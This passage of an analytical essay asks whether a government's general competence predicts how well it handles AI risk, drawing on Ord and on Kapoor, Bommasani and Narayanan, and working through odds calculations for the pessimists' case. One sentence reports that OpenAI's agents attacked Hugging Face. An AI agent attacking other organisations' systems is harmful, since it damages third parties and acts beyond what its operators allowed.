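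AI received far more new attention than pandemic preparedness, even though a pandemic had just killed millions of people and AI had not yet caused a catastrophe. In the 16 months before the talk, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and Britain and the United States founded their AI testing institutes. If a single general quality determined which dangers governments took seriously, we might expect those that prepared poorly for the next pandemic to have ignored AI too.

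This is good evidence that political priority varies between problems, but weaker evidence about performance. A declaration is easy to make, and the American government abandoned much of its 2023 policy within two years. Ord himself noted that countries united against COVID-19 for only a few months before the old divisions returned. AI may have followed a similar cycle, with a second burst of attention in 2026.

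Ord thought highly of the WHO and the CDC before the pandemic, but both disappointed him. One explanation he has heard is that they lost the necessary skills over decades without a serious test. The AI institutes, by contrast, have little experience but get more practice with each new model, so their early mistakes may be a poor guide to how well they will perform in a few years.

### Many institutions or a few

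Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society. But they argue that people and organisations change more slowly, which will limit how fast AI's effects spread. Two of them made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

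Kapoor and colleagues think existing institutions provide stability but also need serious reform. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find faster ways to test drugs safely. They also want societies to pay much more attention to resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risk.

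General competence should matter more for resilience than for stopping a dangerous model. Resilience depends on thousands of hospitals, banks, power companies and local governments, which all have to repair their software and prepare for failures. Across so many organisations, individual differences mostly cancel out. A country's general record is therefore a better guide to how well it will cope with many moderate AI accidents than to whether one company will cause a catastrophe.

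Slow institutional change may also give governments time to prepare, but only for harms that depend on people adopting AI. OpenAI's agents, for example, were able to attack Hugging Face whether or not it had adopted them. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could leave much less time.

### The pessimists' best reply

Pessimists can argue that AI combines three features that have often caused institutions to fail: large profits, an abstract danger and little time. This argument doesn't depend on Soares's claim that humanity is incompetent in general.

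The profits from AI are enormous, and they go to some of the world's most powerful companies. Ord describes how competition between AI labs became a race between the largest technology companies in 2023, when Microsoft used its investment in OpenAI to challenge Google's search business. He worried that the labs' dependence on such companies for computing power would make it harder for them to stop if a system seemed too dangerous. Unlike DuPont, which could sell substitutes for CFCs, a leading AI company has no equally profitable alternative to sell.

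The incidents of 2026 made the danger from AI less abstract. But people can regard an attack on Hugging Face as ordinary computer crime and still doubt that AI could kill everyone.

Lack of time may be the hardest of the three obstacles to overcome. Gray Swan lists four new models from Google and OpenAI dated between 12 and 18 November 2026, while most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after Congress passed it. Countries had years to negotiate the successful international agreements on CFCs and chemical weapons, and more years to carry them out.

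This argument is about difficulty, so it can be right even if competence is mostly specific to each domain. Suppose an average government has even odds of solving an ordinary problem and a very competent one has odds of 4 to 1. If each of the three features divides the odds by three, the average government's chance of success falls from 50% to about 4%, and the very competent one's falls from 80% to about 13%. General competence still improves the odds fourfold, but both governments will probably fail.

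But the pessimists have chosen the features that make AI risk look hard to handle. Other features make it easier, since there are few leading developers to supervise, many officials now care about the problem, and some companies have asked for rules. If two favourable features each tripled the odds of success, the chances would rise to 25% for the average government and 57% for the very competent one. General competence would then matter a great deal, because the average government would probably fail while the very competent one would be more likely than not to succeed.
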